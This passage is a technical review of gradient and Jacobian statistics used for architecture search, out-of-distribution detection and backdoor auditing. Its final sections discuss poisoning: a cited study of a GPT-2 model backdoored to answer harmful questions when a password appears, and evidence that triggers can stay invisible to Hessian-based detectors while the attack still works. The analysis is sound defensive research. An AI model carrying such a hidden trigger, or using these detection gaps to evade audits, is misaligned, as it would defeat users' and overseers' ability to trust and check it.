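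For the Jacobian version, there is an independent test in ICLR Blog Track's *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2022). It used 1,000 architectures from NAS-Bench-201 and computed rank correlations between scores and trained accuracy:

| Data set | Jacobian score | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 images projected onto a hemisphere | −0.25 | 0.00 |
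| Random images labelled by random networks | 0.20 | −0.04 |

The Jacobian score and a simple parameter count both did well on ordinary photographs. But across twelve combinations of data set and architecture collection, the Jacobian score had the worst average rank of the eight methods. Yang (2023) found in *Revisiting Training Free NAS Metrics* that scores of this kind correlate very strongly with the number of parameters and do poorly once that information is removed. This suggests that larger networks in these collections tend to have both higher scores and higher accuracy, and that the score itself explains little.

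*Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) combines correlations of activations with correlations of gradients. It argues that, given enough inputs, these correlations depend only on the architecture in a random network. If so, correlations between images can be compared across architectures only after subtracting the values for untrained networks of each architecture.

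### Near-zero rows inside a network

Training can also change the Jacobian of a hidden layer in a characteristic way. *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs* (Freedman and Mulligan, 2025) studied networks with three inputs, one hidden layer of up to 32 neurons and a single output. Each row of the Jacobian contains the derivatives of one hidden neuron's activation, not of a logit.

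The idea comes from a theorem by Kolmogorov and Arnold, which builds any continuous function from a hidden layer in which most neurons are locally constant at any given input. With two inputs and five hidden neurons, at least three of the five rows of the hidden layer's Jacobian are zero, and the input determines which ones. Freedman and Mulligan asked whether ordinary training produces something similar. They trained networks on a product of three sine functions, on a linear function and on random numbers.

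A row in a trained network is rarely exactly zero, so they needed a cutoff. They averaged the absolute values of each row's entries, rather than the signed values used so far, and set the cutoff at a low quantile of these averages before training. They then extended the method to sets of three neurons, whose rows form a 3-by-3 matrix. Its determinant is zero if any row is zero or the rows are otherwise linearly dependent. If 1% of single rows fall below the cutoff before training, about 3% of triples should count as zero by chance. After training, 12.3% did for the sine product, compared with 3.7% for the linear function and 4.9% for the random numbers. These are percentages of triples, so they don't give the share of neurons with near-zero rows.

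At the batch size used for these results, hardly any rows were near zero for all inputs, so the pattern came from neurons that were inactive for some inputs and active for others. With batches of 32 or 64 examples, some neurons had near-zero rows for almost all inputs. Their weights had become very small, and they were effectively dead.

A zero row in the hidden layer's Jacobian need not produce a zero row in J. In the running example, the second and third logits are h₂ − h₃ and h₂ + h₃. If the third neuron turns off, its hidden row becomes zero, but the two logit rows become identical, both equal to (1, 1, 0, 0). In a classifier where each logit depends on hundreds of neurons, near-zero logit rows would be much more surprising than near-zero hidden rows.

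The pattern accompanied success on the sine product, appearing once the network explained about half of the variance in the target. But networks trained on random numbers with all 1,000 examples in each batch developed nearly the same pattern, even though they couldn't fit their targets. So near-zero rows don't show that a network has learned its task. Freedman and Mulligan mention hints that a penalty against the pattern can prevent learning, which would be better evidence of a causal role. So far they have studied only very small networks.

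### Training that penalises derivatives

Penalising derivatives is also the most direct way to test whether sensitivity affects generalisation, because it changes the derivatives deliberately. Varga and colleagues trained a residual network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test accuracy was 55.6% without a penalty, 57.5% with a penalty on the loss gradient and 59.2% with a penalty on an estimate of ‖J‖². With all 50,000 images plus random shifts and flips, the benefit nearly disappeared. The best single run with the loss-gradient penalty reached 94.1%, against 93.7% without a penalty, and the ‖J‖² penalty gave almost no gain.

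A network that ignores its input has a Jacobian of zero, so a small Jacobian is not good in itself. When Varga and colleagues fitted a sine curve to 100 noisy points, a moderate penalty on the Jacobian cut the test error to about a tenth of its unpenalised value. A penalty over 300 times as strong flattened the curve so much that the error rose to more than 100 times the unpenalised value. The flattening wasn't confined to the training points, so an auditor should also be able to detect it on other inputs.

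Suppose the average row norm in a reference set of ordinary classifiers is 10, with a standard deviation of 1. A sound classifier trained with a penalty that halves its row norms would then be five standard deviations below the mean. A detector that flags any large deviation would rank it as more suspicious than a backdoored model with a norm of 13. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' transformer, trained to be robust with a penalty on the loss gradient, could cause this kind of false alarm.

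Different penalties should affect the statistics differently. A penalty on ‖J‖² shrinks every row, including the part that all rows share, so it lowers the combined size of the row means and standard deviations. A penalty on the loss gradient doesn't act on the shared part, and Varga and colleagues note that this penalty fades as the network fits its training data. A model trained with it might have a fairly ordinary J but unusually small differences between rows. Adversarial training can enlarge the loss gradient relative to J because it lowers the network's confidence.

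The choice of architecture can also lower sensitivity. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (2023) describes architecture searches that aim for robustness and use the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian as one criterion.

The reference set for a detector should therefore include clean models trained with gradient penalties, adversarial examples and data augmentation, as well as ordinary ones. If the suspect model's training recipe is known, the auditor can do better by training a few clean models with the same recipe and architecture and comparing against those. If the recipe is unknown, the auditor can at least measure the model's accuracy under noise and under attack. A model with a small Jacobian that stays accurate in these tests may simply have had robust training, but it could still contain a backdoor.

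## Gradient statistics that flag unusual inputs

When the task is to judge an input, every comparison is within one trusted model, so differences between training recipes no longer cause false alarms. The usual approach is to reduce a gradient to one number and flag the input if that number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The main methods use quite different gradients:

| Method | Function differentiated | With respect to | How it becomes a score |
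|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN (2017) | log-probability of the predicted class | the input | shift the input slightly, then take the highest softmax probability |
| Confounding labels (2020) | binary cross-entropy with a label of all ones | the weights of every layer | a trained classifier combines the squared norms |
| GradNorm (2021) | cross-entropy with a uniform label | the last layer's weights | sum of absolute values |
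| *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) | the predicted logit | hidden activations | zero the most sensitive activations, then combine the new logits |

Only ODIN differentiates with respect to the input. GradNorm and the confounding-label method use weight gradients, so their results are not direct evidence about J or the input gradient of the loss.

Besides the AUC, papers in this area usually report a miss rate, the share of unusual inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones. (They call it FPR95, because they count ordinary inputs as the positives.)

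### ODIN and the centred Jacobian

The highest softmax probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar images, so it can be used to flag them. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN to improve on this score. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. It also moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the predicted class's probability. In one comparison, the two changes cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3%.

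Although the final score is a probability, it contains a statistic of J. When T is very large, all K probabilities are close to 1/K, and the log-probability of the predicted class c is approximately

−ln K + (z_c − mean logit)/T

Its gradient with respect to the input is row c of J minus the average row, divided by T. This is the centred row from earlier, so the high temperature also removes saturation. To first order, the pixel shift raises z_c − mean logit by ε times the sum of the absolute values in the centred row. ODIN therefore ranks inputs by approximately

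(z_c − mean logit) + ε × (sum of absolute values of centred row c)

In the running example with all four pixels equal to 1, the logits are 1, 0 and 4, so the third is 2.33 above the mean. The third logit's centred row is (−0.33, 0.33, 1, 1), whose absolute values add up to 2.67. With ε = 0.1, the gap between this logit and the mean grows to 2.6.

The shift helps only if familiar images tend to gain more from it than unusual ones, which to first order means that they have larger centred rows. One can test this on any network by setting ε to zero and checking whether detection gets worse.

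### Two labels, opposite predictions

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected larger weight gradients on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues expected larger gradients on familiar inputs. Both groups reported experiments that supported their predictions, but they used different labels and looked at different layers.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the weight from a layer's incoming activation aᵢ to its output k is aᵢδₖ, where δₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. A weight gradient can therefore be large because the activations are large or because the loss is sensitive to the layer's outputs. In the last layer, the outputs are the logits, and δₖ depends directly on the label.

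With GradNorm's uniform label, δₖ is pₖ − 1/K, which is largest when the network is confident, as it usually is on familiar inputs. Huang and colleagues also tried using the predicted class as the label. Familiar images then tended to score lower than unfamiliar ones, as the formula implies, but the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

A confounding label is one that never occurred in training, because it marks several classes at once or none. Lee and AlRegib use a label that marks every class. They reason that for a familiar input, the network already has suitable features and only needs to connect them to the confounding label. For an unfamiliar input, it would also have to learn new features, so its weights should have to change more. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) gives the example of a classifier trained on the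 handwritten digits 0 to 8, where a 9 should require a smaller change than a photograph of a dog.

This argument is mainly about the earlier layers, and the last layer need not follow it. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In its standard form it gives class k the probability qₖ = 1/(1 + exp(−zₖ)), and with a label of all ones, δₖ is (qₖ − 1)/K. The table adds up the absolute values of δ for a confident and an undecided set of logits:

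| Label and loss | Logits (6, −3, −3) | Logits (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class, cross-entropy | 0.0005 | 1.19 |
| Uniform, cross-entropy | 1.33 | 0.14 |
| All ones, binary cross-entropy | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| The same, after subtracting 5 from every logit | 0.76 | 0.99 |

With the confounding label, which input has the larger δ depends on the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 5 from every logit reverses the order but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training with softmax and cross-entropy does not directly constrain this level.

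The evidence that unfamiliar inputs produce larger gradients comes from measurements across all layers. In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) trained a residual network on MNIST and computed squared gradient norms layer by layer. The norms were smaller on MNIST test images than on images from five other data sets. The sizes of the activations overlapped, which suggests that the difference came mainly from the derivatives passed back through the network. However, their plots show averages for each class, so they don't show how much single images vary. The gap was also smaller when they trained on CIFAR-10, and smaller still on ImageNet, the data set on which Huang and colleagues obtained their main results.

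The two findings are therefore compatible. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) makes them seem more contradictory than they are by describing both methods as using a uniform label. Lee and AlRegib use binary cross-entropy with a label of all ones.

GradNorm's direction is not universal either. Lee, Lehman and colleagues tested it on two architectures, each trained either on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. For each of the four networks they used six sets of unfamiliar images:

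| Network | GradNorm AUC | Confounding-label AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on SVHN | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DenseNet trained on SVHN | 0.38–0.42 | 1.00 |
| ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.86–1.00 |
| DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.68–0.89 | 0.82–1.00 |

On the DenseNet trained on SVHN, unfamiliar images tended to have larger gradients than familiar ones. The change in architecture alone reversed the direction, since the training data and test images did not change. Anyone who uses a gradient norm as a detector should therefore check whether unfamiliar inputs have larger or smaller gradients on their particular network.

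The confounding-label column isn't a fair comparison with GradNorm. Its detector is a small classifier trained on the gradients of both ordinary and unusual images, and the unusual ones come from the same data set as those in the test. The classifier can therefore learn which direction works instead of assuming one, as GradNorm must. When Huang and colleagues trained such a detector with random noise in place of the unusual images, its miss rate was 15 percentage points higher than GradNorm's.

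Even with labelled examples, the confounding-label detector did poorly when the unusual images resembled the training data. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, its AUC on CIFAR-100 images was 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the highest softmax probability. It did much better on attacks, again after learning from examples of the attack. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib found that it detected PGD examples on a ResNet with an AUC of 0.96, while the softmax probability was at chance.

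### GradNorm without gradients

GradNorm's main test used a 101-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, with four sets of photographs from other categories as the unusual inputs. Its average AUC was 0.863 and its miss rate was 54.7%. The best competitor was the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, with an AUC of 0.827 and a miss rate of 71.0%. ODIN had nearly the same AUC as the energy score, 0.826. GradNorm worked best with the last layer's weights alone. Its AUC fell to 0.811 with all the weights and to 0.764 with only the first block of layers.

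The last-layer version has a simple formula. If h is the vector of activations entering the last layer, each entry of the weight gradient is hᵢ(pₖ − 1/K), so the sum of their absolute values is a product:

GradNorm = (Σᵢ |hᵢ|) × (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/K|)

In the running example with all pixels equal to 1, the hidden values are 0.5, 2 and 2, which add up to 4.5. The probabilities are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.94, and their distances from one third add up to 1.21. The score is 5.4, and computing it takes only a forward pass.

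Huang and colleagues derived this product themselves and presented it as a strength because it combines information from the activations and the outputs. The product had a higher AUC than either the activation factor alone (0.747) or the output factor alone (0.817). Igoe and colleagues argued from the same algebra that the score's success is not evidence that gradients are useful, since both factors come from the forward pass.

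They then looked for better scores of this kind. They also tested a new gradient-based score, ExGrad, which averages the size of the weight gradient over the possible labels, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The small-image column below averages six combinations of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet column uses the same network and four test sets as GradNorm's main experiment:

| Score | Small images, AUC | ImageNet, AUC |
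|---|---|---|
| Distance of the probabilities from uniform | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| The same × sum of activations (GradNorm) | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| Energy × sum of activations | 0.896 | 0.879 |
| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.694 |

On the small images, the probabilities alone worked best, and multiplying by the activations made detection worse. On ImageNet, the activations helped, and energy times activations beat GradNorm. ExGrad beat the other gradient score on small images but was by far the worst method on ImageNet, so results on small data sets do not reliably predict results on larger ones.

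The objection is decisive for the last layer because the product formula is exact there. The gradients of earlier layers don't factor this way and could contain more information. But GradNorm performed worse when it used gradients from earlier layers, and Igoe and colleagues found at most modest gains from including them.

They also tested the theory that gradients indicate how many new features a network would have to learn. They added one training example per class to the loss, so that the network would have to fit the new input without forgetting the old ones. If the theory were right, gradients for the whole network should have worked better than those for the last layer, but the AUC was 0.79 for the whole network and 0.93 for the last layer. This counts against the theory, although they did not test the layer-by-layer norms with a confounding label.

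Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information, but argue that earlier methods used only information that a forward pass could supply more easily. This objection doesn't extend to input derivatives, since the Jacobian J depends on every layer and the last layer's activations don't determine it.

*STOOD-X methodology* (2025) repeats their conclusion, but other recent work still gets basic facts about GradNorm wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as the gradient of the loss for the predicted class with respect to the input, and says it should be larger on unfamiliar inputs. This description reasonably fits a different score. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes GradNorm as a gradient with respect to the last hidden activations, and also says it should be larger on unfamiliar inputs. Treating larger GradNorm values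 as a sign of unfamiliar inputs would turn an AUC of 0.86 into 0.14.

### Concentration in a few activations

One can also differentiate with respect to hidden activations instead of the input or the weights. *GAIA* (2023) does this for convolutional layers and looks for abnormal patterns in the derivatives instead of just measuring their size. The better of its two versions had average AUCs between 0.90 and 0.99 in four settings.

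*Gradient Short-Circuit* hypothesizes that a network's confidence comes from a few activations on unfamiliar inputs and from many on familiar ones. The method computes the gradient of the predicted logit with respect to the activations and zeroes the 5% of activations with the largest derivatives. It then uses the first-order formula to estimate the new logits without another forward pass, and takes their energy as the score. If the hypothesis is right, unfamiliar inputs should lose much more of their energy than familiar ones.

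By default the method uses the last hidden layer. If that layer feeds directly into the logits, the gradient of logit c is row c of the last weight matrix, which is the same for every input. In the running example, the third logit is h₂ + h₃, so its gradient with respect to the three hidden neurons is always (0, 1, 1). Two inputs with hidden values (0.5, 2, 2) and (0.5, 3.9, 0.1) both have a third logit of 4, and the network assigns both to class 3. Zeroing the second neuron lowers the logit to 2 for the first input and to 0.1 for the second. Because the gradient is the same for both, the difference in how much the logit is concentrated in one neuron comes entirely from the activations.

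In this setting, the method therefore zeroes the same activations for every input that the network assigns to a given class. One could identify these activations from the weight matrix without a backward pass. Igoe and colleagues raised essentially the same objection to GradNorm. In deeper layers, however, the gradient varies between inputs.

*Gradient Short-Circuit* reports strong results, with an AUC of 0.936 on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.812 for energy. However, its ImageNet results contain an error. Six of the competing methods have identical results on MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, including the error bars, which is implausible for two different networks. The comparison needs independent replication.

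Independent results give some support to the idea that concentration matters. When Huang and colleagues compared measures of gradient size, the sum of absolute values had a miss rate up to 22 percentage points lower than the Euclidean norm, and using only the largest entry did worst. Igoe and colleagues raised each activation to the power 0.3, added the results, and raised the sum to the power 1/0.3. Activations of (2, 2) and (4, 0) have the same sum, but this measure gives 20.2 for the even pair and 4 for the concentrated one. Multiplied by energy, it reached an AUC of 0.917 on ImageNet, compared with 0.879 for the plain sum. They chose the power using the test images, so the true gain is probably smaller. Still, the pattern is consistent with familiar inputs activating more neurons to a moderate degree.

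Row means and standard deviations would miss such a difference in J, but the sum of each row's absolute values would capture it. ODIN's pixel shift depends on this sum, so for a given row norm, inputs whose centred rows are spread over more pixels gain more from the shift. The evidence from GradNorm and its successors concerns hidden activations and weights, so it doesn't show whether the rows of J also become more concentrated over the pixels of an unfamiliar image. Computing the ratio of the two norms on familiar and unfamiliar images could answer this.

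### Gradient scores in recent comparisons

GradNorm's lead on ImageNet in 2021 did not carry over to other settings. *RankOOD* (2025) compares detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-100, with two sets of similar images and four sets of dissimilar ones. The average miss rates include:

| Score | Similar images | Dissimilar images |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 54.8% | 58.7% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 58.9% |
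| Distance from class averages of activations | 83.5% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 85.6% | 83.7% |

Random guessing has a miss rate of 95%, so GradNorm was only slightly better than chance. ODIN, which needs a backward pass and a second forward pass, did no better than the simple softmax probability.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried to explain why the rankings of detection scores change so much. They varied the architecture, training method and data set, and grouped unusual images by their distance from the training data. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes performed best on nearby images, while scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive on more distant ones. In fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores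 mainly measured how badly a low-dimensional model of the activations fits the input. Simple probability-based scores were best throughout at detecting ordinary misclassifications.

Gradient scores did relatively well in networks with little neural collapse. Neural collapse is the tendency of a trained network's last-layer activations to gather around one point per class, with the classifier's weights aligned to those points. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of collapse to predict a shortlist of detectors for a new network, without showing the predictor any unusual images. When they transferred the predictor from one convolutional architecture to another, the performance gap between the shortlist's best detector and the best available detector was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector.

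They also describe an earlier comparison of 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks that shared an architecture but differed in training recipe. No detector was best for all the networks, so a gradient score's good result on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Any new score based on J should be compared, on the same network, with the softmax probability, the energy and the size of the activations, all of which come from a single forward pass.

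### Sensitive directions and a drifting population

A trusted network can also show whether a whole population of inputs is changing. *Latent Geometry as a Structural Monitor* (Chhabra, 2026) did this for the relays of Tor, a volunteer-run anonymity network, over 67 daily windows between January and April 2026. The network was an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code. J therefore contains the derivatives of the 32 code numbers, instead of logits, with respect to 17 properties of a relay, such as bandwidth, location and time since the last restart.

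Each day, the method computes JᵀJ at the average relay and finds its eigenvectors. The nine with the largest eigenvalues account for at least 90% of the squared Frobenius norm of J. Chhabra treats these nine as the sensitive directions and the other eight as insensitive. The method then takes the average relay's movement from one day to the next and computes the share of that movement's squared length that lies in the insensitive directions.

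In the running example, if the average image changes by (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1), the share is 1 because the logits don't change. If it changes by (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1), the share is 0, as long as that direction counts as sensitive. Both movements have the same length, so an alarm based on distance alone would give the same result for both.

For the Tor relays, the share was normally about 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.11. On 20 February it fell to about 0.26, 4.4 standard deviations below the average. That day, a configuration problem at the internet company Cloudflare made blocks of addresses unreachable. None of the 116 relays that disappeared from the Tor network had an address in those blocks. Chhabra concludes that the monitor detected worse connections between the relays that were still present, but the main evidence linking the drop to Cloudflare is the timing.

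This is the only event with outside confirmation, and the error rates are uncertain too. The alarm never fired in 24 stable windows, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 12%. The baseline period includes 23 to 26 January, which the paper elsewhere classifies as an early warning of a change. The autoencoder's training period also includes the start of a surge in which a single operator added thousands of relays.

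Chhabra also reports that nine directions were enough to reach the 90% level in every window, and attributes this to the structure of the Tor network. But the autoencoder's weights were frozen, so JᵀJ could change only if the average relay changed. The stable number may therefore reflect the autoencoder more than the relays. Repeating the analysis with several independently trained autoencoders, as Chhabra proposes, would help separate these explanations.

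A simpler baseline, which needs no derivatives, is to run the autoencoder on yesterday's and today's average relay and divide the change in the code by the change in the input. For small movements, this ratio is also high when the population moves in sensitive directions.

The method would need adjusting for an image classifier. With 3,072 inputs and ten logits, the logits are sensitive to at most ten independent input directions, so only about 0.3% of a random drift's squared length would lie along them. Nearly every change would look harmless, including a new kind of image that barely changes the logits.

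## What a backdoor does to derivatives on clean inputs

A defender who suspects that a model has a backdoor usually has only clean inputs, on which the backdoor has no visible effect. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, gave a reason to expect that the derivatives at those inputs still contain a trace of the trigger. A trigger is a small change to the input that causes a large change in the loss, so the loss should be steep in the trigger's direction.

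### The first-order argument

If a trigger changes the input x by e, the Taylor expansion of the loss is

L(x + e) ≈ L(x) + (loss gradient) · e + ½ eᵀHe

where H, the input Hessian, is the d-by-d matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input. Suppose a ten-class network gives the attacker's target class a probability of 0.99 on a triggered image and divides the other 0.01 equally among the remaining nine classes. The correct class then has a probability of 0.0011 and the loss is 6.8, compared with nearly 0 without the trigger. If the trigger raises four pixels by 1 each and the first-order term accounts for the whole change, the loss gradient's entries at those pixels must average 6.8/4 = 1.7. For a trigger of 100 pixels the average would be only 0.068, so by this argument small triggers should be the most conspicuous.

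The loss gradient on a clean image can also be close to zero, for example because the network is confident. Granziol and Flynn argue that the second-order term must then account for the change. If the trigger lies along an eigenvector of H, the eigenvalue must be 2 × 6.8/4 = 3.4. They therefore expected poisoned training data to give H a new large eigenvalue, with an eigenvector that looks like the trigger.

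Both steps assume that the expansion stays accurate from the clean image to the triggered one, but turning even one pixel from black to white is a far longer step than the typical distance to a region boundary. Without that assumption, the average slope along the straight line between the two images still equals the total change in the loss. The loss must therefore be steep somewhere on that line, but the steep part can be close to the triggered image.

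### A unit that is off on clean inputs

Suppose a pixel x₄ has the value 0.2 in a clean image and the trigger raises it to 1. The table compares two hidden units that could add to the target class's logit:

| | 50·max(0, x₄ − 0.9) | 5·sigmoid(10(x₄ − 0.9)) |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the logit at x₄ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Added to the logit at x₄ = 1 | 5 | 3.66 |
| Average slope between 0.2 and 1 | 6.25 | 4.56 |
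| Derivative at x₄ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Derivative at x₄ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Derivative at x₄ = 0.95 | 50 | 12 |

The first-order argument predicts a derivative of 6.25 for the threshold unit at the clean image, but the actual derivative is exactly 0, as it was for the fourth neuron added to the running example. The smooth unit has a small nonzero derivative there, about a hundredth of its average slope. First-order features therefore detect this small derivative rather than the backdoor itself.

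Second derivatives don't solve this problem in a ReLU network. Inside a linear region,

H = Jᵀ(P − ppᵀ)J

where p is the vector of class probabilities and P is the diagonal matrix with the same numbers. H therefore contains nothing that J and the probabilities don't already determine, and a unit that is off contributes to neither J nor H. H also shrinks when the network is confident, just as the loss gradient for the predicted class does.

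How much a backdoor leaks into the derivatives depends heavily on the choice of clean inputs. The smooth unit leaks nearly 20 times as much at a mid-grey pixel as at a dark one, and any clean image in which x₄ is above 0.9 reveals the threshold unit completely. A varied set of inputs is more likely to include such images. Even then, the leak may be one entry among thousands, and an entry of 0.046 changes the mean of a row of 3,072 derivatives by only 0.000015.

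Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, describe a similar network, a two-class classifier with three ReLU neurons. Two of the neurons handle the ordinary features. The third responds to the one input number that carries the trigger, and a negative bias keeps it off on most clean inputs. Its output weight must be large to outweigh all the ordinary evidence for the correct class. The derivative with respect to that number is therefore very large when the trigger is present and zero when the neuron is off. Chan and Ong expected the gradients of clean images to contain almost no trace of the trigger, which is the opposite of what Granziol and Flynn expected.

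### The trigger in the input Hessian

Real networks need not resemble either unit, so experiments are needed to find out how much their derivatives on clean inputs reveal about a backdoor. Granziol and Flynn's clearest result comes from a model with no hidden layers, trained on MNIST. They put a 2-by-2 cross in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images of digits other than 0, and relabelled those images as 0. The model's test accuracy was 87.75%, compared with 88.24% for a clean model. The cross worked on 79.8% of the images that both models classified correctly. It was clearly visible in the top eigenvector of H, and the second eigenvector looked like the clean model's first.

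However, such a model cannot keep a trigger from affecting its derivatives on clean inputs, because its J is the same at every input, with or without the trigger. MNIST also lets a model put a large weight on the corner pixels with little harm to clean accuracy, since those pixels are black in nearly every clean digit. In photographs the corners vary, and a network that responded strongly to a bright corner would make mistakes on clean images. Training on photographs should therefore favour a more threshold-like response.

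Their mathematical theory also concerns a linear model, fitted by least squares to labels of −1 and 1. The inputs are random numbers with variance 1. The attacker moves a share θ of them by a distance a in a fixed direction and labels them all 1. If there are many more examples than inputs, the model's derivative in that direction is

aθ / (1 + a²θ)

at every input, clean or triggered. With a = 10 and θ = 1%, the derivative is 0.05, so the trigger raises the output by 0.5, halfway from 0 to the attacker's label. (The published formula is twice as large, because the derivation wrongly sets to zero a term that involves the poisoned examples' original labels. For strong triggers it would predict outputs near 2 on examples labelled 1.) The correction doesn't affect the qualitative conclusion that the gradient aligns with the trigger, and aligns more as the poisoned share grows.

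The trigger was less visible in the derivatives of deep networks. Granziol and Flynn trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of poisoned data. As they reduced the amount, the trigger disappeared from the top eigenvector well before the attack stopped working. At one learning rate, the attack still succeeded 77% of the time with only 0.1% of the data poisoned, and 90% of the time with 0.3%. An 18-layer network trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern, though the image of the trigger was less precise.

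They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer harmful questions only when the prompt contained a password. Poisoning moved the password's five tokens from below rank 30,000 in the top eigenvector to between ranks 57 and 97, but someone who didn't know the password would still have had to look past dozens of higher-ranked tokens to find it.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, explains the gap between a working attack and a visible one with a model whose output is a weighted sum of bumps, one around each training example. At a distance r from its centre, a bump of width ℓ has height exp(−r²/2ℓ²) and slope (r/ℓ²)·exp(−r²/2ℓ²). With ℓ = 1:

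| Distance from the poisoned examples | Height | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |

A triggered input that is almost identical to the poisoned training examples is near the top of the bump, where the attack has its full effect but the slope is close to zero. Granziol proves that the squared gradient there is r²/ℓ⁴ times the square of the attack's effect, so it vanishes as r shrinks while the attack keeps working. The last row of the table is more relevant to clean inputs, because they are far from the poisoned examples and the bump is also flat there.

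Granziol then tested deep residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including a setting where the defender has the poisoned model but only clean data. With enough poison, a noisy copy of the trigger appeared in the Hessian's top eigenvector, in the correct position, although it was sometimes in the wrong place when the training images were randomly cropped and flipped. This is good evidence that ordinary training on poisoned data can leave traces of the trigger in derivatives on clean inputs. The absence of a visible trigger is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because the attack became effective at lower poison levels than the trigger became visible. At the highest levels, the trigger faded from the top eigenvector again, although the attack still worked.

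### Comparing gradient maps between classes

Two early detectors inspect one model at a time, without the large collection of example models that a meta-classifier needs. Both are now mainly of historical interest because their developers tested them on small image classifiers with simple triggers.

In *NeuronInspect*, Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) compute a heatmap for each class and clean image by taking the derivative of the class's logit with respect to the image. The heatmap would be a row of J, except that they discard negative values during the backward pass. They expected the target class's heatmap to highlight the place where the trigger would go, even when the trigger is absent. The highlighted region should be small, compact and in the same place from one image to the next.

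They measure this with three features, all of which should be low for the target class:

- Sparseness is the sum of the heatmap's absolute values.
- Smoothness is the same sum after a filter that picks out differences between neighbouring pixels.
- Persistence counts the pixels that differ between the heatmaps of different images, after a threshold has turned every pixel on or off.

Sparseness depends on the size of the derivatives as well as on how concentrated they are, so it is informative only if the maps have the same scale. The formula for persistence combines the maps with an exclusive-or, which checks whether a pixel is on in an odd number of them. With two maps this finds the differences, but with three maps a pixel that is on in all of them also counts as a difference.

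NeuronInspect adds up the three features, with weights that depend on the data set, and looks for a class with an unusually low total. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its total below the median, divided by the median distance of all classes from that median. For example, if five classes score 12, 11, 10, 9 and 4, the median is 10, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 6, and the median distance is 1. The class that scored 4 has an index of 6. The method ignores the class that scored 12 because its score is above the median. An index above 2, after normalisation, marks a class as a likely target. Using medians keeps an outlier from inflating the estimate of normal variation.

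On MNIST, the index was 3.64 for a one-pixel trigger and between 6.05 and 6.67 for triggers two to four pixels across. On GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of traffic signs, NeuronInspect found the target class in all 20 backdoored models tested, which had triggers 6 to 14 pixels across and indices between 3.04 and 4.03. The researchers also ran Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest input change that makes the model assign images to each class. It flagged only the target class in 11 of the 20 models and flagged no class in five, mostly those with the largest triggers. It also took about ten times as long, 557 seconds on GTSRB compared with 54 for NeuronInspect.

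Persistence contributed most of the signal. On one GTSRB model, the combined index was 4.03. Sparseness alone gave 1.73 and smoothness alone gave 1.36, both below the cutoff. Persistence alone gave 2.9, but it also wrongly flagged two other classes. This suggests that the useful information was the position of the large derivatives and how stable that position was across images. Row means and standard deviations discard position.

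The false-alarm rate is the main unknown. The researchers report only one clean model per data set, with indices of 1.77 for MNIST and 1.34 for GTSRB. If the scores of a clean model's classes were independent and normally distributed, and the index measured standard deviations, each class would have a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2 standard deviations below the median. With GTSRB's 43 classes, 63% of clean models would then trigger at least one false alarm. The real rate could be much lower, since the scores may not follow a normal distribution, but one model isn't enough to tell.

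### Large noise

Erichson and colleagues add random noise to a model's inputs and watch the logits. For small noise, the norm of each logit's row in the Jacobian J predicts that logit's spread, as described earlier. The first-order formula also predicts that the average logit won't change, because the noise has mean zero. In backdoored networks, however, larger noise pulled the predictions towards the backdoor's target class. Erichson and colleagues conclude that this pull is strictly nonlinear, so J at the clean image can't predict it.

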